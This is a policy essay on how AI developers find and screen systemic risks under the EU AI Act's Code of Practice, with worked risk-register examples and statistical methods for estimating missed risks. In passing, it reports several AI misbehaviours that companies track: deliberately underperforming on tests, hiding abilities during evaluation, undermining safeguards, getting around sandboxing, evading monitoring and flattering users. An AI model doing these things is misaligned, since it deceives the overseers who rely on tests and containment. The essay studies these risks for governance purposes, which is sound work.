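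The opposing view is that a frontier-only duty misses harms that come from a model's reach, the number of people and businesses that use it. The Act's recitals give this view some support. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that its reliability and fairness influence them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". While the Code was still in draft, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* accepted that some models below the frontier may pose systemic risks through reach.

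However, a recital cannot override an article. Under Article 3(65), a model's reach can make a risk's market impact significant, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

A better argument for counting reach is that the Commission can classify a less advanced model as posing systemic risk if it has an equivalent impact, based on criteria such as its number of users. If only frontier-specific harms counted, the provider of such a model would have almost nothing to look for beyond the four specified risks, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

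Hacker and colleagues would change the law so that the definition of systemic risk no longer depends on which companies have duties. Lawmakers could then limit the duties to a few large developers without implying that only their models are dangerous. Other models can be dangerous too, as when older image models produced fake nude pictures of real people. Hacker and colleagues also point out that a model can lose its systemic-risk classification when better models appear, even though its risks have not changed. A single risk on a company's list can lose its classification in the same way.

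Under the present law, a workable approach is to compare the levels of risk that models pose as people use them. Extra use should count if it results from a model's capabilities, such as when employers trust it with work they would never have given an older one, but not if people use it more only because it came installed on their phones. This test would still cover some harms that depend on reach, though companies would often disagree about why people use a model.

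### Three candidates

The table applies the nine characteristics to three candidates: AI agents that all stop payments at the same time, hiring tools that discriminate, and emotional dependence on a chat assistant with very many users.

| Characteristic | Payment agents fail together | Hiring tools discriminate | Users depend on a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Passes, if banks trust agents to act alone because of their abilities | Arguable | Arguable, and the weakest point |
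| Significant impact on the Union market | Passes | Probably passes | Arguable |
| Spreads across the value chain | Passes | Passes | Passes if other companies build companions on the model |
| Grows with capabilities | Yes | Mixed evidence | Plausible |
| Grows with reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fast | Yes | No | No |
| Cascades | Yes | Partly, since a lost job can affect credit and housing | Unclear |
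| Hard to reverse | Partly | Yes, for the people rejected | Often |
| Asymmetric | Yes, since one faulty update is enough | Yes, since one model can affect many employers | Partly |

In the earlier example of a payments failure, a much weaker model could have caused the same harm, so a company might have ruled out the risk. But suppose thirty banks use agents, all built on one frontier model, that release payments without a clerk's approval. Banks would not give a weaker model that authority, so a clerk would still check each payment and catch most errors. The risk is therefore higher with the frontier model. Hacker and colleagues count as systemic both the failure of one widely used model and parallel failures by many agents. The other two conditions are easy to meet, because a payments failure disrupts the market directly and the fault spreads from the developer to software firms and then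 to banks.

**Hiring tools.** Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, but they say the evidence that more advanced models are more biased is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the GPT and Llama families. Their case therefore relies partly on advanced models being more widely used and more trusted.

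Suppose an older model screens 2 million job applications a year and wrongly rejects 2 in 100 because of the applicant's name, or 40,000 people. A newer model wrongly rejects only 1 in 100, but employers use it for 20 million applications, so it rejects 200,000 people. The newer model is half as biased per application but does five times as much harm. A company would keep this risk if it compared total harm but drop it if it compared error rates. Under the test suggested above, the total harm counts if employers use the newer model more because it can do more, such as conducting interviews.

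The market condition is also open to interpretation. If "Union market" refers only to economic effects, the company can point to discrimination leading employers to hire less suitable people. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading in which fundamental rights are part of the market that EU law creates, so discrimination counts more directly.

Coverage by another law is not one of the nine characteristics, so other rules on hiring are not a reason to drop a candidate. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act treats AI systems for employment as "high-risk" because of their use, separately from the systemic risks of models. But the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, which also lists threats to fundamental rights, together with the four specified risks,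 among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address.

People have become attached to much simpler chatbots, so a company could argue that emotional dependence is not specific to the frontier. Newer models may be more absorbing, though, because they remember earlier conversations and speak aloud. The company could test this by comparing people who have used the old and new versions for months. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider can test for harm that may only emerge over time.

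The market impact depends on numbers that the company may not have. If an assistant has 100 million users and 1 in 500 becomes dependent, that is 200,000 people, arguably a significant effect on public health. If market impact is read as purely economic, the company would also need evidence of lost work or treatment costs. On the third condition, Hacker and colleagues interpret the value chain as running from a model into the services that others build on it. A developer could argue that harm from its own assistant does not spread along this chain, unless companion apps built on the same model have the same effect.

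Before using the filter, the company should check whether the candidate falls under one of the four specified risks. An assistant that exploited loneliness to keep millions of people talking might fall under harmful manipulation, but unintended dependence probably would not.

In September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate rule for part of this problem. Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, explains that it would require providers to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. The rule would apply to AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors, so it would not protect adults. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, argues more generally that chatbots fall between the AI Act's rules for models and the Digital Services Act's rules for platforms.

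When it is arguable whether a candidate counts as a systemic risk and the harm could be large, it seems better to keep it. Dropping it ends nearly all further work on it, and under the precautionary recital, thin data are a weak reason to do that. A company with dozens of doubtful risks might analyse none of them well, but the Code's principle of proportionality allows less scrutiny for smaller risks. The company could therefore begin the work on dependence with one user study and a single scenario.

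### Recording the decision

A register entry should show which condition decided the outcome and what would change it. The entries for the three candidates might look like this:

| Candidate | Decision | Deciding point | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agents fail together | Accepted | Banks let agents act alone because of frontier abilities | Banks restore human approval, or older models do the same work |
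| Hiring tools discriminate | Accepted | Lower error rate than the older model, but more harm in total | New bias tests, or evidence on why employers switched |
| Users depend on a chat assistant | Accepted provisionally, with a short analysis | No evidence yet on whether newer models increase the risk | The six-month user study ends |

If the company dropped dependence instead, the entry should state which condition dependence failed to meet and give the evidence, for example that users of the 2024 model became dependent just as often. The entry should also name the team that will handle the harm outside the Code's process. Each entry needs a date and a model version, because the capabilities of the most advanced models change.

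The register should also state how the company interprets "specific" and "Union market", so that a reviewer can check whether it applied these terms more strictly to risks that are expensive to address.

Someone has to be responsible for deciding which candidates count as systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four responsibilities that Measure 8.1 requires providers to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A sensible arrangement would have the risk's owner propose a decision, support and monitoring staff challenge it, and assurance staff recheck a sample of dropped candidates. The manager in charge of the release date should not own the risk.

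### From an accepted risk to a scenario and a limit

For each accepted risk, Measure 2.2 requires scenarios of how the harm could happen, and the company decides how many it needs and how detailed they should be. A scenario for the payment agents could read as follows:

> A software firm sells thirty European banks an agent that checks outgoing payments and either releases or holds them. All the agents run on one model. On the last Thursday of November, the model's developer updates it. The new version treats a wage payment as a duplicate if the employer paid the same person the same amount a month earlier. On Friday, the agents hold 12 million wage payments, 400,000 at each bank. Staff at each bank assume the fault is local. They can check 20,000 payments a day by hand, so clearing the queue would take 20 days. The software firm finds the cause on Friday evening but needs until Monday to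 restore the previous version everywhere. Over the weekend, millions of people cannot pay their rent, automatic loan repayments fail, and rumours that the banks are in trouble lead customers to withdraw cash. Several banks that were sound on Thursday ask their central bank for emergency loans.

The company then models the steps and estimates how likely they are. Suppose the developer updates the model 12 times a year, 1 update in 200 contains a fault of this kind that tests miss, and 1 such fault in 4 takes effect just before wages are due. The chance of the scenario is then 12 × 1/200 × 1/4, or about 1.5 per cent a year. These inputs are guesses. Measure 3.4 also allows a verbal rating such as "moderate".

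Finally, the company needs criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Tiers based on what the model can do would not suit this risk, because the danger depends mainly on how many banks share the model and how quickly they can undo an update. The Code allows other criteria for risks it does not specify, so the company could set two limits:

- no update reaches more than a tenth of the payment agents on the same day;
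- every bank demonstrates twice a year that it can restore the previous version within an hour.

With the first limit, the same fault would delay 1.2 million wage payments at three banks instead of 12 million at thirty. A fault would be no less likely, but the other banks could still pay wages while the software firm looked for the cause.

The company should set these limits well before a release. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that setting criteria in advance prevents providers from adjusting their tolerance just before they decide whether to deploy. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. If banks have taken up to 50 per cent longer in real emergencies than in drills, the company should require 40 minutes in a drill to be confident of an hour in a real emergency. The company cannot order banks to hold drills, but it can require them in its contract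 with the software firm.

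## Why searches drift toward familiar and measurable risks

A company can follow every step described so far in good faith and still finish with roughly the list it started from. People begin with lists that others have written, and they know most about the dangers their employer hired them to study. They can test for some harms much more easily than others, and every danger they add creates work and may delay a release.

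### How narrow the lists are

METR's summary of twelve company policies makes it possible to count how many cover each danger. The figures are for December 2025.

| Danger | Policies that cover it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyber attack | 10, or 11 with Cohere's entry on malware |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4, or 5 with Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" |
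| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Damage to mental health, privacy or the environment | 0 |

Severity explains only part of this pattern, though a pandemic would be far worse than a biased hiring tool. The EU Code treats manipulation as one of its four specified risks, yet only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA covered it. Even if the estimates in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues are several times too high, they also suggest that more kinds of risk deserve attention than most companies list.

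The two companies that covered discrimination, Cohere and NVIDIA, are also two of the three without capability thresholds. With only twelve companies, this may be a coincidence, or it may be because both sell mainly to other businesses, for which discriminatory output is a legal problem. But a company that doesn't have to set a threshold for every risk can also more easily list one for which nobody has devised a threshold.

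The lists have changed somewhat since December. Meta's framework now covers more types of risk, including loss of control. California law may have contributed, because Meta also commits in the new framework to giving the authorities summaries of the risks from internal use, which the state requires of large developers.

### Companies copy lists and criteria

A team that starts from a published list tends to judge each new idea by how much it resembles the existing entries. The published lists also influence one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its April 2025 framework that it drew partly on Meta's earlier framework for its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Two of those criteria appear in almost the same words in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. So if both companies leave out the same harm, an outsider should not treat the omissions as two independent judgements that the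 harm is unimportant.

Laws also provide starting lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with EU and California law, mentions "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, then names the EU Code's four specified risks. Its definition of loss of control adds the murder, assault, extortion and theft listed in the California statute. Every signatory to the Code must treat the four specified risks as identified anyway, so the open-ended half of the process has added nothing that the public can see. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI may have considered and rejected other risks, but the section on identification does not mention any.

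The signatories' discussions with the Commission also seem to follow the list, since the taskforce meeting described earlier dealt mainly with the specified risks.

### Specialists build tests for their own fields

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave several reasons for dividing dangers into a few tracked categories. A model may show more of its ability in a field after extra training or with prompts tailored to that field. Separate categories also let the company have specialists build tests and safeguards for each one, and a small set is easier to manage.

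These are good reasons, but the arrangement reinforces itself. A company that lists biological weapons as a risk hires virologists, who build better tests and find more problems, which gives the company a reason to hire more virologists. It may employ nobody who would notice that pharmacy customers are changing their medication doses on a chatbot's advice.

Familiarity can also add useful entries to a list of risks. Meta, which runs Facebook and WhatsApp, includes large-scale fraud and scams among its catastrophic outcomes. METR's summary table does not mention scams for any of the twelve policies. Meta's staff presumably thought of this danger more easily because its users encounter scammers every day.

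Someone needs to be responsible for risks that fall outside every specialist's field. In 2023 OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of researching, monitoring and forecasting catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. If a company were to split such a team among its specialist groups, each group would probably keep working on its own field, and no one might be assigned to look for risks that fall between fields.

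Frequent releases also steer developers toward risks that already have tests. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model, an approach it chose partly because it was releasing models more often. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which may recommend no further action if the scores stay below preset levels.

OpenAI reserves slower methods, such as red teaming by human experts, for "deep dives", which mainly check what the automated tests found. The panel can ask for any other work, and the company also tests models outside this framework. But within the framework, the methods most likely to reveal something unexpected are used mainly on dangers that already have a test.

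### What the inclusion criteria leave out

OpenAI describes its Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations". To enter this group, a danger must meet all five of the criteria mentioned earlier, which the OpenAI framework defines quite strictly:

- **Plausible:** the company can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to the harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm.
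- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost without frontier AI, for example with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it from following.

The table applies the criteria to one danger that OpenAI tracks and two examples from earlier sections.

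| | Help with a biological weapon | Agents withhold electricity | Users depend on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, with tests of laboratory knowledge | Not by testing one model alone | Hardly, before release |
| Severe | Yes | Only in a very large or long blackout | Possibly |
| Net new | Yes | Doubtful, since simpler trading software might do the same | Probably, at this scale |
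| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | No, it builds up slowly and some people recover |

The last column shows that size is not the only thing that matters. If 200,000 people became dependent on a chatbot, as in the earlier example, and 1 in 100 of them came to grave harm, the harm to those 2,000 people would arguably meet OpenAI's standard of severity. The danger would still not qualify because it develops slowly, even if the company found a way to measure it.

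Measurability is not one of Meta's four criteria, but the plausibility criterion partly requires it, because Meta considers a danger plausible only if it can define at least one scenario to simulate. Meta says that harms that unfold gradually, or that people can partly remedy, remain serious but belong to other safety processes.

Meta's treatment of loss of control shows that insisting on measurement may leave out important risks but can sometimes help with unlisted ones. The company covers two failures, losing the ability to evaluate a model before release and losing the ability to monitor it in operation, because it can identify and measure the paths to them. It leaves other scenarios, which may be just as important, for further research. But it also chose these two because many routes to disaster would have to pass through them. Tracking these two abilities is therefore a sensible way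 to prepare for harms that nobody has described.

Other developers require evidence of a risk before listing it, so Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks off their list for open-weight models. Yet they explain that developers cannot observe how people use a model after downloading it, and that decentralised release makes its effects harder to track. The rule therefore requires evidence that open release makes difficult to collect. The same framework adopts limits on loss of control from a companion document, which makes the omission less serious.

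It would help if companies distinguished risks they believe to be small from risks they do not understand. Collman and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's 2025 decision to leave persuasion out of its commitments. They would accept a well-supported estimate that the chance of catastrophe was below some percentage as a reason for the omission, but not poor understanding, since a poorly understood risk may be large.

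### Dangers without a threshold

OpenAI puts some of the dangers that fail its criteria into its Research Categories. In April 2025 there were five categories: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. The company promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. But these categories have no thresholds, so no test result in them can stop a release by itself.

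Some of the categories still have consequences. For example, if a model might be hiding its abilities during a test, OpenAI may use a cautious upper estimate of what it can do. If a model is already rated High in a tracked category, long-range autonomy can trigger a required report on safeguards against misalignment.

The breach of Hugging Face suggests that the division into two groups matters. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with both strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get around sandboxing, the isolation of a model from other computers. The company tracked cyber skills but left autonomy in the research group. OpenAI had described something close to this danger more than a year before the breach, but had set no threshold for autonomy. Such a threshold might not have prevented the breach, which also depended on how the company secured its tests.

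Companies can also give less weight to judgements without numbers when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, described earlier, in the same month as the framework. The testers who sensed a problem had only their impressions to weigh against good scores. Without a test for flattery, nobody could say how flattering the model had become or how much would be too much.

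The framework mentions that OpenAI was already studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. But the company had no corresponding check before release. Solving this problem would have required a question that staff must answer before every release, even if only with a written judgement, rather than a new research team.

Meta has an unusual clause that could counter the drift toward familiar and measurable risks. A model can reach Meta's highest risk level through novel catastrophic risks that the company "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods", so the lack of a measurement is a reason for more caution. The clause is hard to interpret because it appears to apply only when the model would also make one of Meta's threat scenarios possible and the company cannot reduce the risk. Even so, other companies could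 usefully adapt it by saying more simply that an unexplained catastrophic danger counts as severe until someone shows otherwise.

### What a new entry costs

Under the OpenAI framework, a model rated High in a tracked category needs safeguards before release. If the rating is Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Each tracked category therefore adds a possible reason to delay a release or halt development.

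Events at OpenAI in August 2026 illustrate how a risk category can disrupt development. After finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber attack, OpenAI tightened several safety practices. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Many research projects related to Astra or cyber skills also remained on hold. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. OpenAI says the measures reflect a broader tightening of standards, so not all of the delays and overhead come from one category. But a manager who has seen them will probably think carefully before approving another category.

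Collman and colleagues go further and argue that competition gives companies a strong incentive to avoid an honest estimate of total risk. This is plausible, though they infer it from the companies' situation and from what the frameworks omit. No company has said in a published document that it left out a danger because listing it would be too expensive.

Persuasion is the clearest example of a risk that could once block a release but no longer can. In 2023 OpenAI tracked it on a four-level scale. A model was rated High if it was as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and OpenAI could not deploy a model that remained at High after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category, explaining that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which cover only severe harms as it defines them, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. These reasons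 are arguable. No single company can protect an election, but a company can still decline to release an unusually manipulative model.

The EU Code then made manipulation a specified risk, and OpenAI included it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework has a table of tiers for each of the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The Code requires measurable tiers for specified risks, so either the full version of the framework that goes to the AI Office includes tiers for manipulation or OpenAI has not yet met the requirement. A law can evidently make a company put a risk back on its list, but someone still has to develop ways to measure it.

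### How OpenAI's search for unknown risks disappeared

The best evidence of drift is that OpenAI dropped a commitment to look for unknown risks from its framework. In December 2023, "seeking out unknown-unknowns" was one of the framework's five main elements. OpenAI promised to continuously look for new categories of catastrophic risk by following research, watching for misuse and regularly reviewing whether to add to its list, which it described as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

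The April 2025 version does not mention this process. Its change log lists twelve changes, including a lower priority for safety drills, but not this removal. OpenAI still promises to review its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and it can add to the Research Categories, a second list that has in effect replaced the process for finding unlisted risks.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them. OpenAI published a change log, but it was not enough to tell which had happened in this case. The company may have continued the work under another name, since a framework lists commitments and not everything staff do. But the passage that introduced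 the process in 2023 gave it no budget or schedule, so few people would have noticed if it stopped.

OpenAI now has an opportunity to restore the process. In 2025 it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for cyber attack, but the announcement still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as Free Press Journal notes.

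### The case for a short list

Astra is also good evidence for a narrow list. In December 2023 OpenAI defined a Critical cyber capability, including the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The 2025 version kept most of the wording. When evidence about Astra arrived more than two and a half years after the first definition, the company had already agreed on a threshold, and it paused work. If it had spent those years writing vague entries on thirty dangers, its staff might still have been arguing about what the evidence meant.

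In 2023 OpenAI wanted to "go deep" in a few categories to test for the worst case in each. A careful test of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen needs specialists, secure facilities and months of work, and a company that spreads the same people over twenty subjects may learn little about any of them. A short list that is similar across companies also lets outsiders compare how safe their models are.

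A wide search also produces false alarms. Suppose a company finds 60 candidate risks a year, of which three are real, and fully evaluating each one takes 100 working days. Evaluating all 60 would take 6,000 working days, or a year of full-time work for about 27 people. If most evaluations found nothing, managers would probably stop taking the search seriously.

These arguments support a short list of dangers with thresholds, but not a narrow search, because the company can check candidates in stages. In the same example, suppose it first spends five days on each candidate, which takes 300 days. If this check passes two of the three real risks and six of the 57 false ones, the company carries out eight full evaluations, which take another 800 days. The total is 1,100 days, or about five people. Because the company misses one real risk, it has good reason to keep a record of the candidates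 it rejected and look at some of them again.

### Remedies and how they fail

No research seems to compare remedies for this drift in AI companies. The case for each remedy depends on whether it counters one of the causes above and how easily a company under pressure could get around it.

A reserved budget most directly counters the pull of specialist teams. In the example, a company with 40 evaluators would set aside five of them for candidate risks that no specialist team covers. Managers may reassign these people in an emergency, however. When a model comes close to a critical cyber threshold, moving every available tester to cyber work looks reasonable, and they may never return to the search. A company could guard against this by publishing how many days it planned to spend on the search and how many it spent. The 2023 commitment might have been harder to drop if it had included such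 a figure.

Outside members can suggest dangers that staff would not think of. Meta already plans periodic workshops, with external experts where relevant, to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and it designs new assessments if the experts find any. But a risk must still meet the four criteria to enter the framework. If a psychiatrist described a serious danger to isolated users, the company would send it to another process because the harm develops slowly. Outsiders would have more influence if they also helped apply the criteria.

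At OpenAI, that would mean a seat on the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. An outsider who annoyed the leadership might not be reappointed. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them, so it would help if members could send the committee a written dissent.

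A register of unmeasurable risks keeps a danger from being dropped just because nobody has a test for it. Its main weakness is that it can become a place for dangers a company has stopped tracking. The Research Categories are close to such a register, and in that revision most of them were dangers of this kind. Three of the five (long-range autonomy, self-replication, and nuclear and radiological threats) came from categories that OpenAI had tracked in 2023. Some of this was later reversed when the *Frontier Governance Framework* gave loss of control exploratory tiers that cover autonomy and evading monitoring, probably because the Code requires tiers.

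Each entry in such a register should therefore have an owner, a review date and a default action that applies until someone develops a way to measure the risk. If the risk is that users become dependent on a chatbot, the default could be that the company adds no features designed to lengthen conversations until it finishes its user study. Because the default restricts the company, it gives the company a reason to pay for the study. The default must be mild enough that staff do not leave risks out of the register to avoid it.

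Rotating the seed lists counters the tendency to stay close to familiar entries. A team might begin one year with reports from hospital pharmacies and bank supervisors, and the next with insurance claims and complaints from schools. It should keep a fixed core of taxonomies, because if it changed all its sources, it could not tell whether a danger was growing or was only mentioned more often in the new sources.

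A company could test rotation with little effort. It could give one group the usual list and another group a different one, have them search separately for two weeks, and then ask a third group to judge the combined results without knowing which group found each one. If the second group found no good candidate risks that the first had missed, rotation would be adding little. The number of candidates that both groups found would also help the company estimate how many risks remain unfound.

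## Judging when the search has gone far enough

No company can prove that it has found every risk, because it has no complete list to check against. But it can measure how much the findings of independent searchers overlap and how often further searching finds new risks, which helps it estimate what remains to be found.

### Two teams and the risks they share

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, also works on lists of risks. Biologists catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If a second catch contains many tagged fish, the first catch was a large share of the population.

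Suppose one team finds 24 risks and another, working separately, finds 18, with 12 on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 18, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the risks, there are 36 in total. The two lists contain 30 different risks, so the teams would have missed about six. In general, if two teams find n₁ and n₂ risks with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

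The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from the 30 already found to about 43, so the teams may have missed anywhere from none to about 13. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single figures because intervals are more informative.

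Now suppose both teams start from the same published taxonomy. They again find 24 and 18 risks, but this time 16 are on both lists. The estimated total falls to 27. The teams have found 26 risks, four fewer than before, yet they seem to have missed only one. A manager who looked only at the estimate would prefer the narrower search.

The formula fails here because it assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a risk found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. Teams with the same starting list, training or employer break this assumption. A partial remedy is to leave out every risk that came straight from the shared list. If ten of the 16 risks that both teams found came from that list, one team has 14 risks left and the other has 8, with 6 in common. The estimated total, excluding the listed risks, is then about 19. The teams have found 16 of these, so by this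 estimate they have missed nearly three.

The formula also assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 50 risks, 30 easy to find and 20 hard. Each team has a two in three chance of finding each easy one and a one in 20 chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 21 risks, 13 or 14 of which the other team also finds, so the formula estimates a total of about 33. That suggests the teams together missed about four risks, when they missed about 21. Unlisted risks are probably hard to find more often than listed ones, so this error matters a great deal here.

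### Comparisons of real hazard lists

Two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to Britain's Ministry of Defence each kept a hazard log. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied capture-recapture to the logs at two points in the project.

| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
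| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

Caseley and colleagues found the change encouraging and thought the contractors' process might have matured. That may be right, but the estimated total at the end is lower than the number of hazards the contractors had already found midway, so some hazards must have dropped out or merged with others. Also, a different auditor compared the logs the second time and may have matched entries more generously.

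Deciding whether two entries describe the same risk takes judgement. One contractor listed stress, poor training and poor manuals where the other wrote only "human error". Loose matching increases the number of risks counted as common to both lists, which makes the search look more complete, as a shared starting list does. The person who matches the lists should therefore have no stake in the search looking complete.

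*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes two workshops held on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each workshop had five people from the same mix of jobs. One group used the structured what-if technique for two hours and found 61 risks. The other used a form of failure mode and effects analysis for six hours and found 72. Fewer than half the risks on either list fully or partly matched one on the other.

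Potts and colleagues estimated that about 190 risks might exist. The two lists together contain roughly 110, so the workshops may have missed about 80. None of the 12 most serious risks that the second group wanted to pursue fully matched a risk on the first group's list.

Even 190 is probably too low. Both groups worked through the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, and the estimate could not allow for dangers that both missed as a result. The diagram included only steps under the service's direct control. Earlier investigations and interviews strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but these were largely missing from both lists. Neither group mentioned needle injuries. The second group discussed whether patients understood their treatment but set the subject aside because it did not fit the procedure.

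Hazard and operability studies in the process industries have produced better figures. The Process Improvement Institute, a process safety consultancy, reports that two equally expert teams studying the same unit agreed on 80 per cent of their findings, and that each missed 5 per cent of the other's major accident scenarios. These figures need independent confirmation, because they come from the firm's own trials and it carries out such studies itself. Caseley and colleagues also cite experiments by Suokas, in which the method had identified 71 per cent of the hazards in accident reports. This is a stronger test than agreement between teams, but it can be done only where accidents have been reported.

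Software engineers have tested capture-recapture most thoroughly, on inspections where several people check the same document for faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method is accurate enough, and that the estimates are substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and corrected them with a factor based on experience. However, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) identified theoretical limits to using past errors to correct estimates, and its data confirmed those limits.

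*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations recommend a model that allows some faults to be easier to find than others. The simplest form of this model estimates the total number of faults by taking the number found and adding a share of those that only one person found. With four searchers the share is three quarters, so if they find 40 risks and 12 of these are on only one person's list, the estimate is 40 + 9, or 49. The review also found that engineers had too little experience of applying capture-recapture.

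An AI developer should therefore use at least four separate searchers or groups and treat the estimated number of missed risks as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to continue, but a low one is weak evidence that the search is nearly complete.

### The chance that the next observation is new

Capture-recapture needs several searchers, but a company can also use one long series of observations to estimate how likely the next one is to reveal something new. Suppose testers record 200 observations of a model's behaviour and sort them into kinds, and ten kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next observation will show a new kind is about 10/200, or 5 per cent. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

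Shuffling the 200 records and looking at the last one shows why the method works. That record shows something absent from the other 199 only if it is the only example of its kind. Ten of the 200 records are the only examples of their kind, so the chance is 10 in 200. The chance that a 201st record shows something new should be almost the same.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to expose flaws. A fuzzer that finds nothing in a week has not shown that the software is safe, but if inputs now rarely produce a response the fuzzer has not already recorded, the next input is less likely to expose a flaw. Böhme ran a fuzzer on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if no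 error has appeared so far, the Good-Turing figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, since a first error would itself be something new.

The estimate applies only to the source of the observations. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, distinguishes what a system has not yet produced in a batch from what nobody has yet discovered. If an AI auditor asks a model only about office work, its observations will soon repeat, regardless of what the model says to patients.

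The result also depends on how finely testers sort behaviour. Suppose they see advice to halve a dose once and advice to double it once. If they file both under "poor medical advice", two kinds seen once become one kind seen twice, and the estimate falls. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found a similar effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, where dividing 14 activities recorded by movement sensors into 78 states raised the estimated share of situations with too little data.

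Most importantly, the estimate leaves out severity. A 5 per cent chance of seeing a new behaviour could come from one harmless habit of speech or from hundreds of rare behaviours, one of which kills people. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation by the harm it could cause, but nobody knows what weight to give a behaviour that has never appeared.

A long test can also miss rare behaviours, such as the earlier example that appears in one conversation in 10,000. If a behaviour never appears in n independent conversations, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about 3/n.

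### Stopping without fooling oneself

A team that recalculates the estimate every day and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a bound that holds no matter when the team stops. The method resembles a gambler betting repeatedly against the claim that new kinds of failure are still common. The gambler gains money after each session without a new kind of failure and loses money after each session with one. The team stops when the winnings are too large to be plausibly explained by luck.

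Li and colleagues tried this on records of real coding agents, in which a language model had identified the failures and software had sorted them into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one session in ten would bring a new kind of failure. When they used a cheaper automatic judge and checked only some of its decisions, they needed 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

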